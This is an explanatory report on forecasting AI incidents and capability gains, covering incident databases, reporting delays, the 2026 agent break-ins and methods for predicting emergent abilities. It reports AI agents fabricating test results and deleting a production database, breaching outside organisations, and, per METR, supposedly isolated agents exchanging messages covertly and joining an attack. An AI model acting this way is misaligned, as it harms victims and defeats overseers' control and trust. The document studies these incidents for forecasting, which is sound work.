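For example, an agent might try 201 times in a month to delete protected data, with safeguards blocking all but one attempt. The exact 95% interval for the chance that an attempt succeeds then runs from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. If the agent makes twice as many attempts the next month and the safeguards work equally well, the expected number of deletions doubles.

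This reasoning requires the ratio to stay the same. In 1931 the safety specialist H. W. Heinrich estimated that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury at work. Later researchers disputed the ratio and pointed out that minor and serious accidents often have different causes.

The ODCV-Bench failures are technical mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or leaving out a required argument. Clearer tool descriptions might prevent many of them without making the agent any less likely to break a rule. The benchmark also grades how serious each run's misconduct was, but Yan and colleagues didn't test whether technical failures predict those grades.

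Individual accidents can make a warning sign look more reliable than it is. Yan and colleagues recount that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 after fabricating data and test results. To judge whether fabrication is a warning sign, a forecaster would also need to know how many agents fabricated results and then did no further harm. A fair test would require logging near misses automatically, before anyone knows the outcome, and checking whether runs with more near misses end in serious failure more often than other runs of the same task.

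## Forecasting incident counts from public databases

The companies that run AI agents own the step-by-step logs, so outsiders who want to forecast AI harm mostly rely on incidents that have become public. Two of the best-known collections of these incidents have very different counts. In about May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

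### Why the totals differ

This sixfold gap probably comes from how each collection finds and merges reports. Definitions don't explain it. The database includes near harm, which is classified as a hazard in the monitor, so on definitions alone the database should have more incidents.

Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The database's editorial guide, revised in October 2026, requires a specific event that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors can include an event in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but they usually leave it out if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They also leave out benchmark failures, routine outages and demonstrations of attacks that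 harmed nobody. They add later articles or lawsuits about a recorded event to its existing entry.

The database had just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues, so its total nearly doubled in about 20 months. Some of the new entries describe old events that contributors had only just noticed. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, so the totals depend partly on how much time a small group can spare.

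The monitor relies on software. The OECD says a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and merge events with similar summaries. The OECD warns that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

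A larger total doesn't mean better coverage, as the search for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, mentioned earlier, shows. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries in the monitor and 12 in the database. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained from the monitor and six from the database. The searches weren't identical, because the researchers first filtered the monitor for American incidents of certain kinds.

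### What a count can't separate

The expected incident count is exposure × incident rate × probability of being reported. If the yearly count doubles, each row of this table explains the rise equally well.

| Explanation | Exposure | Incident rate | Reporting | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 |
| More dangerous systems | ×1 | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |
| More press interest | ×1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
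| Much wider use of safer systems, with more press interest | ×4 | ×0.25 | ×2 | ×2 |

An analyst who knows the count and the exposure can calculate the product of the other two factors, but not each one separately.

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for an incident to reach a public database: the harm is detectable, someone recognises AI as a cause, a record survives, someone reports it, the database picks up the report, and the event fits the database's definition. If 70% of the remaining incidents meet each condition in turn, about 12% reach the database. At 80%, about 26% do, so the count more than doubles without any change in harm.

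Some analysts compare themes instead of totals. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media and child safety, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. If every theme grows at the same rate, the shares stay the same. But a theme's share can fall while its count rises, so the shares can't replace a forecast of the number of incidents.

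### Late reports and the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents gained access to the systems of several outside organisations. Four cases show how much the delay between an event and its disclosure can vary.

| Case | Date of event | Date it became known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest |
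| Google's break-in | May | Google confirmed it in September | 93 to 152 days |
| Access to Australia's Medicare system | 18 June | The government received a report on 10 September | 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 3 to 5 days |

If we count Anthropic's disclosure as one case for now, a forecaster on 31 August would have seen one case from April, none from May or June, and one from July. A month later, the same four months had one case each, because the May and June cases were reported late.

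Counting by date of disclosure misleads in a different way. There were no disclosures from April to June, two in July, none in August and two in September. A Hawkes model fitted to these dates would show clustering, even though the events were spread evenly. The disclosures may well have influenced one another, since news of one break-in gives other companies a reason to search their own logs.

*Nowcasting* corrects recent counts for events that nobody has reported yet. The simplest version divides by the share of events that have usually come to light after the same amount of time:

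estimated events = events reported so far / share usually reported by that age

Only one of the four cases became known within 30 days. If one break-in from September had become known by the end of that month, this formula would estimate four in total. With no reports, it would estimate zero, which is a poor answer when three quarters of events take longer than a month to emerge. If events follow a Poisson process and the delays don't depend on how many events occur, a better formula for the missing part is

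expected unreported events = monthly rate × (1 − share usually reported by that age)

The four cases give a rate of about one a month. On 1 October, the expected number still unreported would be 0.75 for September, 0.75 for August and about 0.7 for July, or a little over two in total. The chance of at least one unreported case would be about 89%.

Four cases give only a rough estimate of the rate and the delays. They also exclude any break-in that is still secret, so the true delays are probably longer. But companies that now search their logs more often may disclose new break-ins sooner, which would make the correction too large.

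Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to the AI Incident Database. For deepfakes since 2021, the median reporting delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months. They therefore adjusted the counts for the last four months, multiplying the most recent by up to five. Reports about driverless cars took longer, with an average delay of 170 days. They adjusted only the last six months of that series, although according to their fitted delay curve, nearly a fifth of reports take longer than six months to arrive.

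These delays run from the event to the publication of an article, and there is a further delay before an editor adds the article to the database. An analyst can measure the total delay by comparing old snapshots of the database with the current version, because the snapshots show how many incidents from a given month were on record when each snapshot was taken.

### One event or 700

METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. This counts as one event if the unit is the attack, or about 700 if the unit is the participating agent.

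Under the AI Incident Database's guide, editors can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They can add a separate entry for a part of the campaign with, for example, its own victim, date or consequences, but they should not create one for every post or target. By these rules, the attack on Hugging Face is most naturally one incident. Anthropic's disclosure is harder to classify because its models breached three organisations. Editors could reasonably create one entry for the whole episode, one for each victim, or all four. The monitor's software might split either story further if press coverage continued for more than four days.

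A forecast of how often such attacks will happen should count this as one incident. The agents shared information, so their decisions were not independent trials. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.5, the design effect described earlier reduces 1,200 agents to an effective sample of two.

The number of agents still matters for severity, and a forecaster can model it separately. If attacks follow a Poisson process with an average of λ a year, and each involves a random number of agents, then

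expected agents involved = λ × average size

variance = λ × average squared size

Suppose there are ten attacks a year on average, of which nine involve one agent each and one involves 700. The expected number of agents involved is 709 a year, with a standard deviation of 700. A forecaster who treated each agent as an independent event would get a standard deviation of only 27.

### A forecast for 2030

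In November 2025, the winning team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict the number of incidents each year through 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals, gave recent years more weight and allowed the trend to change in 2021. They also checked the model against a negative binomial, which allows more variation. Their median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500.

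The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase within five years, but that ratio starts from 215, which their table gives as the total for 2024. Compared with their forecast for 2025, the increase is 4- to 8-fold.

For a year still in progress, they scaled up the count so far:

estimated annual total = incidents so far / usual share of the year's incidents by this date

If 70% of a year's incidents usually occur by the end of September, 210 incidents by then would imply 300 for the year. But the usual share is calculated from past years, for which most late reports have arrived, while the current count is still missing some. The estimate will therefore tend to be too low, as the team acknowledges.

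To test the model, they forecast each of three past years using data from the years before it. The baseline took the average of the previous three years and scaled it by recent growth. The baseline's error for 2022 can be calculated from the published average.

| Year | Actual incidents | Model forecast | Model error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
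| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had a smaller average error than the baseline only because of 2024; the baseline was closer in the other two years. All three of the model's forecasts were too low, and in 2023 the actual count was 2.6 Poisson standard deviations above the forecast, so a plain Poisson interval would have been much too narrow.

The team widened its intervals until they covered all three outcomes, so those outcomes can't also serve as an independent test. Even without this tuning, three successes out of three would be consistent at the 95% level with a true coverage as low as 37%. The intervals also narrow relative to the forecast as it looks further ahead, when they should widen. Their average relative width was 1.68 in the one-year-ahead tests, but the interval for 2030 is only about 0.66 times as wide as its median forecast.

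In these tests, the model forecast a fast-growing series one year ahead with errors of 5% to 19%. The tests didn't cover the year-to-date adjustment, which the team switched off, or any forecast more than a year ahead. The database's weekly snapshots go back only to March 2021, so nobody can yet reconstruct the data a forecaster would have had six years before a known outcome.

The forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents, or about 37 a month. The database grew from 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025 to 1,460 in about May 2026, which is also roughly 37 a month. This match is only weak support for the forecast, because the new entries include events from earlier years. Even if it proves accurate, the forecast predicts the size of the database rather than the amount of harm.

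### Driverless cars and the missing collisions

Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports for driverless cars, which are much more complete. Companies that test these cars in the state must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers used 793 of these reports. The AI Incident Database had 75 driverless-car incidents from all locations between 2014 and early 2025, so it probably contained no more than a tenth as many.

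A low share could still support a forecast if it stayed constant, because both series would rise and fall together. But 57% of months had no database entries, and the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collision reports. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to at most 0.20, with the database lagging by two months, and this was not statistically significant.

The researchers then used fixed rules to assign each month in both series to one of six phases, based on its number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases range from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through "Rapid Expansion" to "Rare and Mitigated", and the purpose is to help governments choose a response. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

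κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The rules place every month without an incident in "No Evidenced Occurrence", which covers 54% of months in the database and none in the Californian record. Agreement therefore could not exceed 46%, or a kappa of about 0.4. The observed value is still far below this limit.

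Such sparse counts also make the phases sensitive to small choices. Raising one threshold to 0.5 standard deviations reduces the share of months in "Endemic and Unmitigated", the worst phase, from 30% to 10%. With counts this low, the threshold essentially determines the label for a month with a single incident.

The AI Incident Database and collision reports from California diverged most seriously in October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions in the state fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database showed a slight rise, which the researchers attribute to press coverage. A forecaster who used the database alone could have predicted more incidents just as most of Cruise's exposure disappeared.

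The choice of date can also reverse a trend. The database's driverless-car counts rose by about 44% every 37 months when grouped by date of incident, but declined when grouped by date of report. The articles also come in bursts, with 565 covering the 75 incidents.

Mileage adds information that neither set of dates provides. Between December 2020 and November 2024, driverless cars in California drove 23.4 million miles, and the database listed 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents was roughly flat over this period, while the rate per mile fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not greater danger, explains the volume of incidents. This is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the calculation divides incidents from several places by miles from California alone.

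The forecast for the following year was 0.8 incidents per month, close to the long-run average, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The lower limit is negative because the model does not account for the fact that counts can't fall below zero. A Poisson distribution with the same average would give a range of zero to three.

### Three forecasts for deepfakes

No regulator collects reports of deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure indirectly. They counted the stars, a form of bookmark, that GitHub users had given to eight deepfake tools, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. They also used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for press interest. Their data contained 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

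They fitted a negative binomial model to the monthly counts and measured how far the actual number was from the prediction:

excess risk = log(actual / exposure) − log(predicted / exposure) = log(actual / predicted)

PELT, the changepoint search described earlier, found a lasting rise in this excess from March 2022. There were 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before the break and 6.5 after it. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, and the researchers argue that their adjustments revealed the change a year earlier.

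Deepfake incidents have certainly increased, but the date of the increase is uncertain. When the researchers tested other ways of discounting old GitHub stars, the break moved to February 2022, while their preferred 24-month half-life put it in September 2021 in the same test. They link the March 2022 break to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere they say Roop triggered a "viral explosion" in 2023.

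The excess also doesn't measure risk per use, because exposure cancels out of the formula and affects the result only through the prediction. The prediction already includes an accelerating trend, so a month can have many incidents and little excess. With a lower penalty for changepoints, the last segment, from February to September 2025, has 13.2 incidents a month, the highest level in the data. But its excess is close to the historical average, and it is labeled "Rare and Mitigated" under the six-phase rules. This makes it hard to assess the researchers' description of the rise as irreversible.

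They then forecast the next twelve months with three standard methods.

| Method | Incidents a month | 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | The count settles at a high level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Recent growth continues |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | The peak has passed |

The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest, although all three methods used the same data. The intervals for Prophet and the Gaussian process don't overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong. Each interval allows for error within one method but not for the possibility that the method is unsuitable.

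The researchers give an average of 9.3 incidents a month for planning, and recommend preparing for several scenarios. That recommendation is more useful than the average because, if each method is equally likely to be right, the differences between them alone add a standard deviation of 5.6 incidents a month. The forecast period ended in September 2026. If the delays haven't changed, its count should be nearly complete by early 2027.

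### Expert judgement informed by the models

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such model can determine the phase of a risk by itself. They propose that experts decide, using the models and their own knowledge of the industry, much as public-health officials declare the stage of an epidemic.

Their demonstration uses driverless cars. They excluded incidents with Tesla cars, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe. On that assumption, risk depends mainly on the number of miles driven, so the important dates are those when companies started or stopped driving. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an early Cruise collision in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023 from the database's reports. They say these events identify two of the most important changes in the Californian collision record.

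This is a reasonable reading of the history, and a model given only monthly counts could not have produced it. But it has serious weaknesses as a test of expert judgement. The paper doesn't describe an actual panel of experts, and the people who chose the dates also analysed the collision record. The two Cruise dates are six and two months from the nearest changepoints in that record. With five changepoints in just over six years, about three quarters of months are within six months of one, so a randomly chosen date would often match too.

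The assumption about safety is a bigger problem for forecasting. An expert who assumes that cars don't become more dangerous can't detect when a software update makes them more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

The case for experts is stronger when someone has to interpret a particular event, because experts can use facts that the monthly counts leave out. An expert who read that Cruise had suspended its cars would have lowered the forecast at once, while the database's count was rising. For deepfakes, an expert would know that no company can recall software that thousands of anonymous users have already copied.

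A researcher could test this properly by giving experts only the reports available on a certain date and asking for the probability of different numbers of collisions in the next six months. Comparing the forecasts with the mandatory record would show whether the experts did better than the models, and whether experts who saw the models' output did better than those who didn't. Such checks matter because the public may mistake an informal judgement for a measurement. In 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in the *Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study".

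### What reporting laws will supply

California's rules for driverless cars provide a fairly complete count of incidents and the mileage. The newer laws on AI in general will provide much less data, at least to the public.

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that these reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the definition excludes many harms most people would consider serious. The EU has also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026, so forecasters won't have a long series of incident counts from this source for years.

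California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require only a handful of leading developers to report incidents involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control over a system. Neither law requires public disclosure. Break-ins by AI agents seem close to what the laws cover, but unless officials publish the reports, outside forecasters will still depend on companies to disclose the break-ins themselves. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents.

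The reports could help the authorities that receive them learn of incidents sooner, including some that never reach the press. They won't provide an incident rate unless developers also report exposure, such as the hours agents have worked. A new law will also raise the share of incidents reported. A forecaster who knows when the law takes effect can treat the counts before and after that date as separate series, or link the two series by continuing to count the incidents that would have become public without the law.

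## Predicting a capability gain before it appears

Incident records cover only what existing systems have done. A developer about to train a larger model also wants to know whether it will be able to do things no current model can. As developers add parameters and computing power, a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text, falls smoothly and predictably. Scores on particular tasks are less regular and can stay at the level of guessing across several model sizes before rising steeply.

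### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities *emergent* and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

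A forecaster can mistake a model's failure on a task for a limit of its design. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with the same general design and about eight times the training compute, scored well above chance.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has L steps, each step succeeds independently with probability s, and the answer earns credit only when every step is right, then

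task success rate = s^L

Here are the results for a ten-step task.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Expected passes in a 100-item test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 11% | 11 |
| 90% | 35% | 35 |
| 95% | 60% | 60 |

If a task requires ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the task score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. Early progress is also hard to detect on a test of 100 such tasks, because a model with 50% step success has a 91% chance of scoring zero. By the rule of three, a score of zero is compatible with a task success rate of up to 3%, which corresponds to a step success rate of about 70%. A model that scores zero may therefore be fairly close to a steep rise in its score.

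Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test items, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rates the correct option as most likely. Part of that concentration may reflect how often BIG-Bench uses those rules.

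If the loss per token falls as a power of model size, their argument gives a curve that a forecaster can fit:

−ln(task success rate) = c × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give a set of scores to try it on. In three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Fitting the curve to the first two scores predicts 72% for the largest model. A straight line through the same two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts only 32%.

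The curve's success is encouraging, but its forecast depends heavily on the smallest model's score. If that model had scored 2% instead of 1%, the forecast would have been 56%, and if it had scored 0.5%, 81%. The calculation also uses a formula that researchers proposed after seeing the jump.

### What the scoring explanation leaves open

A user who asks for a sum or a working program needs the whole answer to be right. A rise in task success from 11% to 60% between two models is therefore a large practical change, even if step success rose smoothly. Partial credit helps forecasters only if they have a suitable measure and know how to convert it into task success. The formula s^L assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true.

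Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even while scores stayed near chance. But the loss didn't indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

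Smoother measures don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with the probability a model gives to the correct option on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a threshold. The same happened with the Brier score, a squared-error measure of those probabilities.

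### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a small model's success rate is tiny but not zero, more sampling can reveal it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method called PassUntil:

1. The tester generates answers to a problem and checks each one automatically.
2. Sampling stops after r correct answers, usually one or two, or after a limit such as 100,000 attempts.
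3. If this took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.
4. The tester repeats this for models of several sizes, fits the curve above and extends it to a larger model.

Researchers trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of models with 2.4 billion parameters. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average success rate, and another by fitting a separate curve to each problem. For problems where successes were too rare to use, they fitted the curve to the loss on the correct answer instead.

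| Test (training data) | Actual success rate | Single curve | Curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval coding (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval coding (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date understanding (code and text) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Film titles from emojis (code and text) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the better forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value. That must be partly luck, because the estimate for each problem depends on one or two successes. The error in the last row was 19%, larger than the single curve's 9%. Still, these are good forecasts of success rates that a small conventional test would barely detect.

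The forecast range was short. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.6 times as much training compute, because the researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size.

Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upwards. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, the average value of 1/K is nearly seven in 1,000, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. The bias is larger for rarer successes, so it can make small models look too good and the trend too flat. Stopping at the second success and using 1/(K − 1), where K now counts the attempts up to that second success, removes the bias, provided the tester doesn't reach the limit first.

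The method worked less well on eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the curve predicts. The other three were so hard that some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that the number of steps in a task can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the curve, the easy steps soon become reliable and the hardest one increasingly limits progress, so the task as a whole follows the curve or falls behind it.

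They suggest instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster as the model grows. Sampling would mostly detect the slower mechanism until the faster one overtook it, so a forecast made before then would be too low. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the results better, but they didn't use it to predict a larger model's performance. They also note that the method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

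### Fine-tuning weaker models

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of a task, can make an ability appear in a model that would otherwise be too weak. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when stronger models would show the ability without fine-tuning. They describe accuracy with a flat line that starts to rise at a threshold:

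accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is roughly the accuracy from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. A better model has a lower loss, so fine-tuning, which lets weaker models succeed, raises E. With D examples, the threshold is

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecaster fine-tunes several weak models on different amounts of data and fits both formulas together. The forecaster then sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

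The researchers fitted these formulas to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with results from models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
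|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

These results are best cases. On GSM8K, a later forecast that used more data narrowly failed. The researchers also compared different versions of the threshold formula on the same four benchmarks, so errors on a new task may be larger. Even a 4.3-fold range would not have covered the eightfold gap in compute between GPT-3 and PaLM on Word in Context.

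Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a model larger than any they had. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, every LLaMA 2 model solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they couldn't check this. They warn that the method may fail for models with a different architecture or training process, because two such models can have the same loss but different abilities.

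For dangerous abilities, the fine-tuning results matter even without the extrapolation to the next model. If a weak model gains the ability after a few hundred examples, anyone who can fine-tune it already has access to that ability.

### Predicting from general ability

The third method does not require training new models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores. The first, general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

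Within each family, the factors rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although some families gain more from the same compute than others. The researchers then relate the factors to success on a harder task:

ln(success rate / failure rate) = weighted sum of the factors + constant

Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems in a hard task, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to its log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate). The success rate would rise to 13%, then 53%, then 89%. This looks like a jump on an ordinary graph, even though the log-odds rise by the same amount each time.

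Ruan and colleagues report that this method predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Pooling many model families gives a forecaster far more data points than a single family, which usually has three to five models. But the 97% figure applies to the benchmarks in the analysis, and a new task may depend on an ability that none of them measures. The weights for a new task also must come from models that already have some measurable success on it.

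### When identical training runs split

These three methods date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on models that are now old or very small. Hu and colleagues' idea of estimating success separately for each problem has held up well. The 2025 study of repeated attempts described earlier also found that success rates differ widely between requests. Later work has cast more doubt on judging a model size by a single training run.

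Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. A number called the *seed* determines both. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as choosing all the starting weights again.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers with hundreds of different seeds. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. When the researchers plotted performance against model size for one seed at a time, it jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose steadily for others.

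They checked whether the scoring rule had caused the split by using a continuous measure, each model's largest loss on any token of the answer. The models still fell into two groups, which is evidence against the view that a smoother measure will always remove a jump.

The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size, as did their average accuracy, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A developer who trains one model at each size will usually see something close to the most common result, and so may see a jump where the probability of success has changed only a little.

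There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. Models with one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were. At three layers, a group of successful runs appeared suddenly, well before most runs succeeded. A forecaster can therefore use the first few successes among many small runs as an early warning, which a single run would probably not provide.

To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and randomized the weights of the final attention layer and output layer. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group with accuracy near zero and a group at 25% or more. When it made up over 20%, all 80 runs reached about 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models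 reached that level with only 10%.

This experiment is weaker evidence about real capability jumps. Guessing gives 25% on these four-option questions, so the split is mostly between models that had relearned how to give a valid answer and models that hadn't. The runs also shared nearly all their original training. Training a large model from scratch dozens of times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how often the largest models would split this way.

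### Forecasting a split outcome

An average over seeds can describe a result that never happens. Suppose 60% of runs at some size reach 90% accuracy and the rest score zero. The average is 54%, but every single run will be at least 36 percentage points away from it. A better forecast gives a 60% chance of about 90% accuracy and a 40% chance of about zero. In general,

P(result) = q × P(result if the run succeeds) + (1 − q) × P(result if the run fails)

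where q is the probability of a successful run. The forecaster has to estimate how q changes with size as well as how good the successful runs become. Averages can even hide the direction of progress. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found sizes at which average accuracy fell as models grew, because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving.

Suppose 10 of 40 runs succeed at one size and 20 of 40 at twice that size. The odds of success have tripled, from 1:3 to 1:1. If they triple again with the next doubling, q will be 75%. But with only 80 runs in total, the approximate 95% interval for that forecast is 42% to 93%, even if the odds rise by the same factor with each doubling.

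Forecasters usually have only a handful of runs, so they know much less. If 30% of runs at some model size would succeed, five runs have a 17% chance of all failing. One failed run is therefore poor evidence that models of that size can't learn a dangerous skill, and another developer's model of the same size might have it.

### Phase transitions during training

In physics, a *phase transition* is an abrupt change in a system's overall state, such as water boiling. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer that they trained on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They report that its output changed from fragments to coherent words at a distinct point in training, while the loss curves showed no break. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so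 their word counts could make a smooth improvement look abrupt, as exact-match scoring does.

*Grokking* is stronger evidence of an abrupt change. Power and colleagues, whose work Hong and Hong review, trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders. The networks first memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly began to answer new examples correctly. Memorising the examples and learning the rule are different solutions, so the jump isn't just an effect of strict scoring on long answers. Rubin and colleagues derived this kind of sudden switch mathematically for a two-layer network.

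These jumps happen during the training of a model of fixed size, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how large a model must be to gain an ability. They do show that a flat score partway through training is weak evidence about the finished model. Hong and Hong report that Agarwal and colleagues found that the internal structures behind the new ability formed gradually while accuracy was still flat. Researchers could get a warning by measuring those structures, but only if they already know what to look for.

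A steep rise in scores does not by itself establish a phase transition. Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should speak of emergence only when a network has also developed a new, simpler internal representation of the problem. A developer preparing for a dangerous ability has to plan for the steep rise either way, but evidence of a new representation would be a reason to distrust a curve fitted to earlier results.

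### Gains that don't come from size

All the curves above assume that developers keep training and using models in much the same way. A new technique can raise a model's performance without changing its size, and developers who test it on small models may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. In the studies that Wei and colleagues collected, prompting a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning to follow instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped those with around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from fine-tuning smaller models with a different architecture, so the size at which a technique starts to work can change.

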